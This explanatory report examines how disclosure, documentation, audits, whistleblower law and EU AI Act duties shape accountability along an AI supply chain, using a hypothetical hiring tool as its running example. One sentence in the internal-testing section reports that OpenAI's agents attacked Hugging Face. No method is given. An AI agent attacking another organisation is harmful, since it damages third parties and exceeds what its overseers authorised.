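# Transparency and Accountability in the AI Supply Chain: How Disclosure Affects Responsible Practice

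## What transparency and accountability mean in the AI supply chain

In AI governance, transparency means making information about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, available to people who would otherwise lack it. This information might include the sources of a model's training data, test results, known limits or incident reports. Internal transparency makes it available to people within the company, such as managers, lawyers and testers, while external transparency makes it available to customers, authorities or the public. Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies call for more of both, usually on the theory that people will work more responsibly if they know others can see their work, and that someone will be able to hold them to account if they don't.

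The theory predicts how people behave and what happens to them when they behave badly, but neither prediction follows from disclosure alone.

### The sunlight remark

The case for disclosure is usually traced to Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913) wrote that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants", a line that advocates of disclosure still quote. He was addressing a fairly narrow problem. Investment bankers were taking large commissions for selling stocks and bonds, and the small investors who ultimately paid them did not know the amounts. Brandeis wanted every circular and advertisement to state the commission in large type. He expected that investors who thought it excessive would refuse to buy, and that bankers, anticipating this, would charge less.

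The evidence for that refusal was thin. It came from one poor season in London, when the public took only about 10 per cent of nine new issues and a newspaper blamed resentment of the underwriters' commissions. But the proposal came with conditions that the slogan leaves out. Brandeis thought that filing the figures with a government office would be almost useless, because the knowledge had to reach the investor. In his view, an earlier British disclosure law had largely failed, partly because the facts went only to an official and partly because investors could waive their right to them. He does not say in the chapter who would check that the commission in large type was the true one.

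*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of early adopters who build systems from several cooperating language models, found that they saw transparency as enabling compliance, accountability and legitimacy. One of them pointed to model cards, short standard documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people in ten organisations for *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, and found that practitioners also credited transparency with responsible practice and accountability, "internally and externally".

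### One product, three organisations

Brandeis's banker dealt directly with the investor, but an AI product usually passes through several organizations. With a hiring tool, for example, a model company trains a large language model. A software firm builds a product on it that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist, and a retailer buys that product for its human resources department.

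The model company and the software firm are both providers, organisations that develop a model or system and supply it to others. The retailer is a deployer because it uses the system in its own work. It is the software firm's customer, and the software firm is the model company's customer. The job applicants are affected persons because the retailer uses the system to help make decisions about them, though they never use it and may not know it exists. An AI supply chain consists of the organisations whose data, models, software and services make up the product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a real case in which exam-proctoring software for universities repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service.

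Each organisation in the hiring chain sees something the others don't.

The model company knows, or could find out, what text it trained on, how it tested the model and what it changed in the last update. It probably doesn't know that anyone is using the model to rank job applicants. Cobbe and colleagues observed that providers who sell access to models over the internet typically do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend to do. So the company can't easily test for the harm that matters most here.

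The software firm sees its own code and tests. It sends a CV to the model company's servers and receives a score, but it has no access to the training data or the reasons scores shifted after an update. The European Union's AI Act requires the model company to give the firm some documentation. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that this documentation includes only some of what the company must prepare for regulators and describes the model, its development and its data at a high level. The Act nonetheless makes the software firm responsible for showing that the finished hiring product complies.

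The retailer sees the scores, the instructions for use, its own applicants and whom it hired, but it may not know what the underlying model is. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Even applicants who know that AI screened them lack information about which factors it extracted, how it scored them and where the cut-off was, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of AI hiring.

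Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation can see only the instructions it contributed, although the model acts on all of them together. The retailer might add an instruction to favour recent experience without knowing that the software firm's prompt already marks down gaps in employment. Parents returning to work would then be penalised twice, a result neither organisation chose.

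Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. Most actors know their direct partners, and perhaps those partners' partners, but little beyond that. Secrecy is only part of the reason. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways in which the organisation using a system can stay ignorant of a risk that arose further up the chain. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may have created the risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' components and appear only once the system is in use.

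Disclosure rules are hard to apply when harm comes from the interaction between two companies' systems, because neither company has a fact to disclose. For example, the language model might summarise CVs by non-native speakers slightly less fluently, which hardly matters in most uses, while the software firm's scoring rule rewards fluent summaries. Both companies could publish honest documents about their own parts, and the shortlist would still contain few non-native speakers. The AI hiring study describes this outcome in general terms, saying that each party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates. It is hard to say how often this happens because AI supply chains are poorly mapped. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) aims to document who depends on whom instead of assuming a structure.

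### What counts as accountability

"Accountable" often serves as simple praise, roughly a synonym for open and conscientious. Many researchers on AI governance prefer a stricter meaning from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, treats accountability as a relationship with seven elements:

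1. an actor stands in a relationship to a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

A forum is whoever is owed an account, such as a manager, a customer, a regulator, a court or the press. Transparency gives a forum information, and Bovens regards it as a very important prerequisite for accountability. But it isn't accountability itself, because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum".

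In the hiring chain, public visibility and accountability can each exist with very little of the other. Suppose the model company voluntarily posts a model card on its website. Anyone may read the card, so nobody in particular is responsible for reading it. The company decided what to include, and the card describes the model but probably leaves out the company's conduct, such as why it skipped a test or who approved the release. A reader with a question has no right to an answer. Suppose instead that the retailer's contract with the software firm gives the retailer the right to see bias test results, question the firm about them and cancel if the answers are poor. That arrangement has all seven elements, yet the information may reach only one reader and stay confidential.

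Bovens wrote "consequences" rather than the more usual "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without formal power to punish anyone, and because forums can reward actors as well as penalise them. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. The consequence may come from a different body, as when auditors expose waste and a parliament then puts pressure on the minister. It only has to be possible. Without that possibility, on Bovens's account, an actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing.

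*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses an arrangement in which customers serve as the forum for AI companies, refusing to work with a developer if they find its information inadequate or its performance poor. But refusal only hurts a supplier that needs the customer. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a large provider usually relies only a little on each of its many customers, while each customer may rely on the provider for functions its business cannot do without. In the hiring chain, the retailer may have considerable leverage over a small software firm, but that firm probably has almost none over the model company.

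The software firm is a forum when it holds the model company to account and an actor when it answers to the retailer. Bovens describes the same double position for ministers, who call civil servants to account and must answer to parliament, and for middle managers in any hierarchy. Internal transparency works through such managers by giving them information they can question their staff about and that their own superiors can question them about.

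Accountability in this sense also comes in degrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI governance arrangements on Bovens's three conditions (information, debate and judgement) and calls accountability "strained" when, for example, the information depends on self-reporting. By that standard, much of what AI companies publish about themselves can support only strained accountability, whatever the penalties for inaccuracy.

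### Clear or opaque, soft or hard

*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, a 2007 article by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, divides each term into two kinds. Clear transparency reveals how an institution really behaves, including how it makes decisions and what results from them. Opaque transparency releases information that doesn't reveal this, because the disclosure is either nominal or unreliable. Soft accountability is answerability, the duty to give answers. Hard accountability adds the possibility of sanctions.

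A software firm practises opaque transparency if it announces its commitment to fair hiring and says that it tests its product regularly. Its transparency is clear if it publishes the share of men and women the product shortlists for each type of job, with the date and the model version. The firm is softly accountable if a retailer that uses the product can demand an explanation of those numbers. It faces hard accountability if the retailer can cancel the contract or a regulator can fine the firm.

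Fox concluded that transparency doesn't necessarily lead to accountability. Opaque transparency gives a forum no usable information. Clear transparency can produce answers, because plain facts prompt pointed questions, but sanctions require a body with the power to impose them, and disclosure doesn't create one. Exposure on its own works through shame, so an actor that feels no shame can ignore it. Fox was writing about public institutions and argued largely from concepts, so the article doesn't show how often disclosure by a software company leads to answers or sanctions.

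Fox calls soft accountability a form of accountability, but Bovens would not, because it lacks the seventh element. A company that describes itself as accountable because it answers questions may be right in Fox's terms, but that description leaves open whether bad answers have any consequences.

### Explainability and responsibility

Explainability concerns why a system produced a particular output, for example why one applicant scored 62. Transparency covers much that is unrelated to any single output, such as who supplied the data, who ran the tests and what has gone wrong before. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. A company can publish a model in full even though nobody can explain why it gave the applicant 62, and Punzi and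 colleagues count even open-source models as opaque in this respect. A vendor can also show a reason for every score while keeping its training data and test results secret.

Responsibility can mean having a duty to do a task or, as in "responsible practice", doing it with care. Here that would include testing the hiring tool for bias before selling it, warning buyers of its limits and withdrawing it if it does harm. A person can be responsible in both senses even if no forum ever questions them. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental body's AI principles, describes accountability, responsibility and liability as "closely related yet different". The difference matters for the software firm because it is legally responsible for a system whose central component it cannot inspect.

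Transparency also depends on who needs the information. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that treating transparency as a property of the AI system in isolation leads to "tokenistic disclosures" with no particular purpose. The model company's engineers, the retailer's recruiters and a rejected applicant have different questions, so a document that helps one group may be useless to another.

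### Five steps from a fact to a change in conduct

Suppose a tester at the software firm discovers that the product scores CVs with a career break lower than otherwise identical ones. Five things have to happen for this finding to lead to accountability.

1. Someone records it. The tester writes the result down, with the date and the model version.
2. It reaches a forum. The firm's head of compliance receives it, or the retailer, a regulator or a journalist does.
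3. The forum understands it. The retailer's recruiters grasp that the product will push returning parents down their shortlists.
4. Someone checks it. An auditor examines the product against stated criteria, whether as a member of the firm's own staff (an internal audit) or as an outsider (an external audit).
5. A consequence follows. A manager holds back the release, the retailer cancels, or a regulator imposes a fine.

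The order of the five steps can vary a little, since a regulator may check a claim while trying to understand it, but all five are generally needed. Some disclosure schemes provide for only the early steps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which deals with the public registers in which authorities list their algorithms, cites the public administration scholar Albert Meijer's condition that openness can help hold an authority to account if somebody is able to work through what it releases. A register designed without any idea of who would do this publishes information but does not provide for its use.

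In theory, transparency also leads the firm to build a better product in the first place, before the tester discovers anything. The firm's managers foresee that the result will come out, that the retailer will understand it and that they will lose the contract, so they fix the scoring before launch. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions. Bovens makes the same point about public bodies, which adjust their policies in advance because they expect a forum's disapproval. Brandeis expected bankers' pay to "adjust itself automatically", and people have had a similar hope for the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of what industrial plants release.

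Disclosure is hard to evaluate because companies anticipate the consequences of what they disclose. If this anticipation works perfectly, contracts are almost never cancelled, and fines and scandals are just as rare. An outside observer would see the same thing if nobody read the disclosures. Anticipation can also discourage testing, since a manager who expects trouble from a bad test result might decide not to run the test.

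What people anticipate also depends on their beliefs, which may go beyond the facts. Bovens mentions school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents complained or moved their children in response, yet school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This gives some support to the view that being visible changes people even when the last step is weak, but the support is limited because school heads can feel obliged to explain themselves without running their schools any better.

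For an organisation that does weigh the odds, the sequence is fragile, and an invented figure shows how fragile. Say that each step holds four times in five, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one time in three. Making one step perfect, say by recording everything, raises this only to 0.41. If one step holds just one time in ten and the others stay at four in five, the total drops to about 0.04. To bring the whole sequence up to four times in five, each step would have to hold about 96 times in a hundred.

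The same arithmetic applies to anticipation. Suppose finding and repairing the bias costs the software firm €100,000 and its managers care only about money. With a roughly one-in-three chance of facing a consequence, the repair pays only if that consequence would cost them more than about €305,000. With a chance of about 0.04, the consequence would have to cost them more than about €2.4 million, which may well exceed the value of the retailer's contract.

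The weakest assumption here is that the steps fail independently. If they tend to fail in the same cases, because a firm that is careless about one step is careless about the rest, the chance of all five holding could be as high as 0.8. If they fail in different cases, it could be as low as zero, because each step could stop a different fifth of the findings. Inside one company, the steps probably succeed or fail together to some extent. In a supply chain, the tester may work for the software firm, the reader for the retailer and the checker for a regulator, and good habits in one organization do little for the others.

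## How written records affect conduct inside a company

The tester who found that the hiring product marks down career breaks has colleagues who could fix the scoring before any retailer buys the product. Inside one company, the writer, the reader and the person who can stop a release may all work on the same floor, so a written record should be more likely to change conduct here than anywhere else in the supply chain. However, there is less evidence that it does than the popularity of documentation templates suggests.

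Companies keep several kinds of records. PyKale's *Process transparency*, teaching material on machine learning, distinguishes four kinds of information: substantive (data, code, test results), procedural, governance, and compliance with outside standards. The tester's result is substantive information, while a note of who saw it and decided to ship anyway is governance information and would matter much more to a court.

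### Noticing a problem on the page

One argument for documentation is that questions on a form make engineers think about issues they would otherwise miss. A datasheet, for example, is a short document that accompanies a dataset and states when, where and how the data was collected and which uses it suits. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether engineers who have a datasheet notice more ethical problems.

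Boyd gave 23 people who work with machine learning a sample of 171 photographs of faces and a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had picked the photographs so that 89 per cent appeared to show white people and 71 per cent men. Eleven randomly selected participants also received a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes, and Boyd told them only afterwards that the study was about ethics.

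Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to datasheets about 15 per cent of the time. The datasheet also disclosed that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, which a company might leave out of its own document.

In the interviews afterwards, Boyd moved gradually from general questions to asking outright whether participants had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named one. The only participant who never did had received a datasheet but hadn't read it. Most of these engineers evidently knew enough to see a problem but hadn't had occasion to think about it. A colleague who asks about such issues at the right moment might do as much good as a datasheet.

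Some participants' comments suggest how a datasheet can help or mislead. One engineer skimmed it and joked about not caring, until reaching the question of whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already aired the concerns, but still read it critically. Participants who noticed a problem still had to decide what to do about it, and one who had a datasheet thought it worse to miss a thief than to flag an innocent customer.

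All of this concerns reading records, but the usual claim is that writing one makes the author reflect. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing that claim in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer questions from a datasheet. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often had trouble providing the information that someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need. The study was small and had no comparison group, but its results are discouraging for anyone who expects filling in a datasheet to prompt reflection.

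The choice of questions probably matters too. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the Canadian government's register of AI systems. The register has fields for such things as capabilities, data sources and vendors, but Das and colleagues found that it obscures how much discretion staff exercise, what training they need and how they handle uncertainty. Public agencies wrote those entries for publication, so a company's internal forms may be better. Still, people tend to answer the questions they are given. If the software firm's template has a box for overall accuracy but none for accuracy by group of applicants, the tester can fill in every box without mentioning the career breaks.

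The practitioners in Heger's study also wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible. This could help later readers, since PyKale notes that software-generated audit trails can make some records more reliable and cheaper to produce. But because no one has to think while software writes a log, a company that automates its records loses whatever reflection the writing prompted, though Heger's study suggests this loss may be small.

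### Expecting to explain a decision

A record can also influence people before they write it. If the product lead knows that someone will ask why the scoring rule penalises gaps in employment, she may think harder about the rule. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews many psychology experiments on this question.

Research has found that expecting to justify a decision makes people more self-critical only under fairly specific conditions. They have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they have to be unaware of the views of the audience they will answer to. That audience has to want accuracy, care more about how they reached the decision than about a particular outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

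Timing and uncertainty about the audience matter because thinking takes effort and people have easier ways to satisfy a questioner. They can say what the questioner wants to hear, if they know what that is, or defend a position they have already committed to. When they can do neither, the best preparation is to imagine what a critic might object to and deal with it in advance.

An ordinary launch review meets few of these conditions. The product lead may have worked on the scoring rule for months before anyone asks about it, and she probably knows that the managers reviewing it want to ship. She therefore has a strong incentive to write a document that defends the product. To do better, the firm would have to tell her before she starts that a knowledgeable reviewer who has not stated a view will ask how she chose the rule and what alternatives she considered.

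Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability virtually always influences decisions, "but it's not always good". Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that more effort can make a judgement worse. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to flawed performance evaluations and to more stereotyping by age, which is a concern for a firm that sells hiring software.

Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Real managers usually know who they answer to and what those people like.

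### When a manager sees the choice but not the result

The economist Andrea Prat showed that observing an expert's choices can make those choices worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) concerns an agent who has private information and wants to appear competent. A principal, such as an employer, may observe only the results of the agent's actions, or the actions as well. When the principal can observe the actions, the agent may be tempted to ignore the private information and do whatever the principal expects a competent person to do.

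A simplified case with invented figures shows the temptation. Suppose 70 per cent of the software firm's planned releases are sound. Half its testers are able and always judge a release correctly, while the other half are right only half the time. Nobody knows which testers are which, including the testers themselves. A tester picked at random is therefore right 75 per cent of the time. If this tester sees a warning sign, the chance that the release really is faulty is

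(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.56.

If wrongly holding a release costs as much as wrongly shipping one, the tester should recommend holding it.

Now suppose the manager sees the recommendation but not how the product turns out, and assumes that testers report what they see. Able testers recommend release 70 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of releases are sound. Poor testers do so 50 per cent of the time. The manager's estimate of the chance that a tester is able is then

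- after a recommendation to release: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58;
- after a recommendation to hold: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38.

A tester who cares about reputation recommends release and keeps quiet about the warning. Once all the testers reason this way, the manager learns nothing from their recommendations.

If the manager instead learns only whether the call proved right, a correct call raises the estimate to 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67 and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The tester who has seen the warning now expects an average estimate of about 0.56 × 0.67 ≈ 0.38 from recommending a hold and about 0.44 × 0.67 ≈ 0.29 from recommending release, so the tester does better by being honest.

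The problem in this example would also disappear if the manager saw both the recommendation and the outcome. Prat's finding is stronger because it covers cases where seeing the action does harm even when the principal also sees the outcome. This can happen when one kind of private signal is a sign of ability, so experts want to look as if they received it. The company then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell which of its experts are good.

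AI testing has an extra difficulty because holding back a release often produces no result. If the software firm never ships the faulty scoring rule, no returning parent loses a job because of it, and the tester who objected may never get proof that they were right.

Companies may still have good reason to monitor staff. Prat assumed an expert exercising judgement, but a company may instead worry that a tester will skip the tests. In that case, more information about effort generally helps an employer write a better contract, as the economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). Logs of whether the tests ran are therefore less troubling than records of who argued for what.

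Prat also proposed that decisions should be disclosed only with or after their consequences. The US central bank provides some evidence on delayed publication. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that verbatim records of their meetings existed, and the bank then agreed to publish them after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared meetings before and after this change and found signs of both greater discipline and greater conformity. Their measure of members' influence suggested that the discipline mattered more. These findings may not apply to software testers, but researchers can rarely compare what people said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it.

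Prat's warning about watching actions can be reconciled with Lerner and Tetlock's preference for asking about process. The tester in the example knows which recommendation will impress the manager, while the people who became more self-critical in the experiments didn't know what would impress their audience and had to give reasons as well as a verdict. The software firm could probably get some of the same benefit by requiring every tester to write down the best case against release, whatever they recommend, so that raising an objection would no longer single anyone out.

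### A reader who can stop the release

A record affects conduct more dependably if it goes to someone who can hold the product back. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an internal audit for this purpose in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The company's own auditors follow a product through development, and every stage produces documents.

| Stage | Main documents | Who could act on them at the software firm |
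|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | The product lead, who can narrow the use or drop it |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved and affected; notes from interviews with staff | The auditors, who learn whom to question about each decision |
| Artefact collection | Design checklist; datasheets and model cards | The auditors, who can refuse to begin testing while documents are missing |
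| Testing | Results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail; chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Engineers, who can repair the fault, and the head of compliance, who can ask for a delay |
| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks; history of design decisions; summary report | Senior managers, who can release, delay or cancel |

Internal auditors could find the career-break problem at almost any stage, and they usually start earlier and see more than external auditors. While scoping the audit, they might ask which applicants automatic scoring could disadvantage. Interviews might reveal which engineer chose the rule and why. While collecting artefacts, the auditors might notice that nobody has broken down the test results by employment history. They could then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, which would give senior managers a measured effect to consider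 before launch.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the scheme with an imaginary company, so their example shows how an audit could work but not how often audits stop anything. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that careful auditing is slow in an industry where companies like to move fast. The last column of the table depends on authority that a company has to grant, because a product lead can refuse a head of compliance who can only ask for a delay.

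Internal tests sometimes stop a release. In the week ending 3 October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This is a very clear case of a bad test result leading to a costly decision. But it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and drawn a great deal of criticism. The same result might have had less effect without the attack and the criticism that followed.

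### Late records and powerless readers

A record that staff write after a decision can't improve that decision. It may also describe the decision poorly, since people tend to defend what they have already committed to. If a software firm ships a product in March and asks for the risk assessment in April, the product lead will probably remember the reasons for shipping better than the reasons against.

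Outsiders have trouble telling how common this is because they mostly see published documents. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The delay doesn't show whether the company had thorough internal records at launch, though it may well have. Published documentation also got thinner in 2025. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) reports that the average score on Stanford University's index of AI developers' transparency fell by 17 points in a year. Companies can keep good internal files while publishing less, so the fall is weak evidence about what their own managers see.

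In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention amid the time pressure of companies organised around launches. Ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on. They also took a personal risk by raising problems.

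In Fox's terms, a reviewer who can demand an explanation but can't delay a launch provides soft accountability at best. That may be enough when the product lead is conscientious or hadn't noticed the problem, but it does little when she knows about the problem and wants to launch anyway.

### Why lawyers discourage candid records

The tester's note can hurt the firm even if no manager reads it. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If a rejected applicant sues and finds a note that reads "the model penalises career breaks, and we should fix this before launch", the firm can no longer plausibly say that nobody knew about the problem. A lawyer who wants to limit that risk may tell staff to write less, to discuss problems by phone, or to involve lawyers so that the firm can claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with them confidential.

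In the 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had trained employees to be careful about certain words and to copy lawyers into messages, and it deleted internal chats after a day by default. The case concerned competition, not AI safety, but the same habits would make an internal AI audit difficult.

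Caution about records also carries legal risks. In another competition case against Google, brought by the games company Epic, the judge told jurors they could infer that deleted chats would have been unfavourable to the company. And a firm with no test records will struggle to prove that it took reasonable care. But these risks fall mainly on companies that destroy documents or need to prove what they did, and a company that never writes a conversation down has no record of it to destroy.

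Lawmakers can make it safer for companies to be candid. US federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Since 2005 a federal law has also protected certain reports that hospitals make to improve patient safety. A similar protection for AI testing would probably encourage more honest records. But a privilege strong enough to reassure the software firm's lawyers could also keep the finding from the retailer, the rejected applicant and the court, any of whom might otherwise hold the firm to account.

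### Staff as a route to the outside

When managers ignore a record, an employee can take the information to someone else. Whistleblower laws protect employees who do this, but the protection depends heavily on who they are and what their complaint concerns.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes publication and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause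 more than $1 billion in damage. Employers may not retaliate for such reports or use a contract to prevent them.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem, and inform officers and directors every quarter. This is a fairly direct remedy for the problem of readers who lack the power to act, because a safety researcher's concern reaches the board even if the researcher's manager would rather ignore it, although directors still decide what to do about it.

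These clauses don't help the tester at the software firm, because her employer doesn't develop the most powerful models and a biased shortlist isn't a catastrophe under the statute. If she worked in California, she would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report suspected violations of law. The European Union's rules would help her more. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, including reports from contractors and former staff. People can report a breach directly to an authority, and can go public if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent.

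On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the company's framework for handling risk, according to *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by the Beijing newspaper 新京报. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as Constantin reported. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep a single human error from causing a disaster. He also thought new rules and laws would not be enough, according to The News International.

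SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include newspapers or magazines, and the statute covers specific dangers and violations, so a complaint that a company is "not careful enough" is hard to fit under it. Contracts may also restrict what employees can say publicly. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away the vested equity of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

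OpenAI told Robinson it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The decision to shelve Astra that same week partly supports this reply. According to Robinson's essay, OpenAI could produce a safety report for launch after launch and still take too little care. The essay is one person's judgement, but it comes from someone unusually well placed to compare the reports with the work behind them.

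## How information passes between providers, deployers and customers

The retailer that buys the hiring product needs to know that the product marks down applicants for career breaks, but it has no contact with the tester who discovered this, so it depends on the software firm to pass the finding on. The software firm depends on the model company for anything it can't learn by running test CVs through the model. The companies that build AI therefore have to pass test results, known limits, data sources and instructions for use down to those that use it.

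Other facts are visible only to the retailer, such as that its recruiters never look past the first twenty names, that a regional manager has begun using the tool for promotions, or that people returning from parental leave have stopped getting interviews. The retailer has to tell the software firm about real uses, failures and the people affected, because the firm needs this information to repair its product.

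Commercial incentives favour passing information downstream. Buyers ask for documents and suppliers win business by providing them, which may be one reason companies that sell to businesses tend to score higher for transparency. The retailer gains less from reporting upstream. Its report might improve the product for its competitors, and if it has used the tool in a way its contract forbids, the report would also disclose the breach.

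The simplest channel is a document such as a model card, which a provider can write once for all its customers. But it can't cover what happens when a particular customer combines the model with its own scoring rule. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such documents describe particular stages in a system's life and are of limited help in understanding how several companies' systems connect.

### What EU law requires suppliers to pass on

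The EU's AI Act makes some of this sharing compulsory. In the hiring chain it creates four duties.

| Who must share | With whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Software firm | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| Model company and other suppliers of components | Software firm | Information, technical access and help, as set out in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 |
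| Software firm | Retailer | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| Retailer | Software firm | Relevant findings from monitoring the tool, including serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |

The last three duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months for uses such as recruitment, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards for high-risk systems.

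The model company's documentation has to give the software firm a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include test results or the methods the company used to look for bias in its training data, although the company must document those methods for regulators. A firm that makes hiring software would probably find them more useful than the number of parameters.

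Many large model companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that includes a standard documentation form. For each item, the form shows whether the information goes to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities or to companies that build on the model. Signatories also promise to publish contact details for requests and to answer these companies' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. In Bovens's terms, this comes closer to accountability than a posted model card does, because a company building on the model can ask a question and expect a reply, although it still has no way to penalise a bad one.

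It is less clear what the written agreement between the software firm and its suppliers must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act doesn't specify what a supplier must share, only that it must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the software firm to comply. This allows agreements to suit different kinds of product, but Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to supply high-risk products. The paper appeared in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and technology companies have an interest in how far the duty extends.

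Instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They also have a legal effect, because they help define the system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

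If the retailer drops the hiring product and asks a general-purpose chat assistant to rank CVs, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose and so legally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. But the Act makes an exception if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use can release the company that knows most about the assistant from handing over its documents.

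The retailer itself must monitor the tool, alert the software firm and the authorities if it sees a risk, and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an unlawfully discriminatory shortlist could count. However, the retailer would have to notice the discrimination before reporting it, and a recruiter who reads a shortlist of twenty names doesn't see which applicants the tool left out.

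### Contracts and questionnaires

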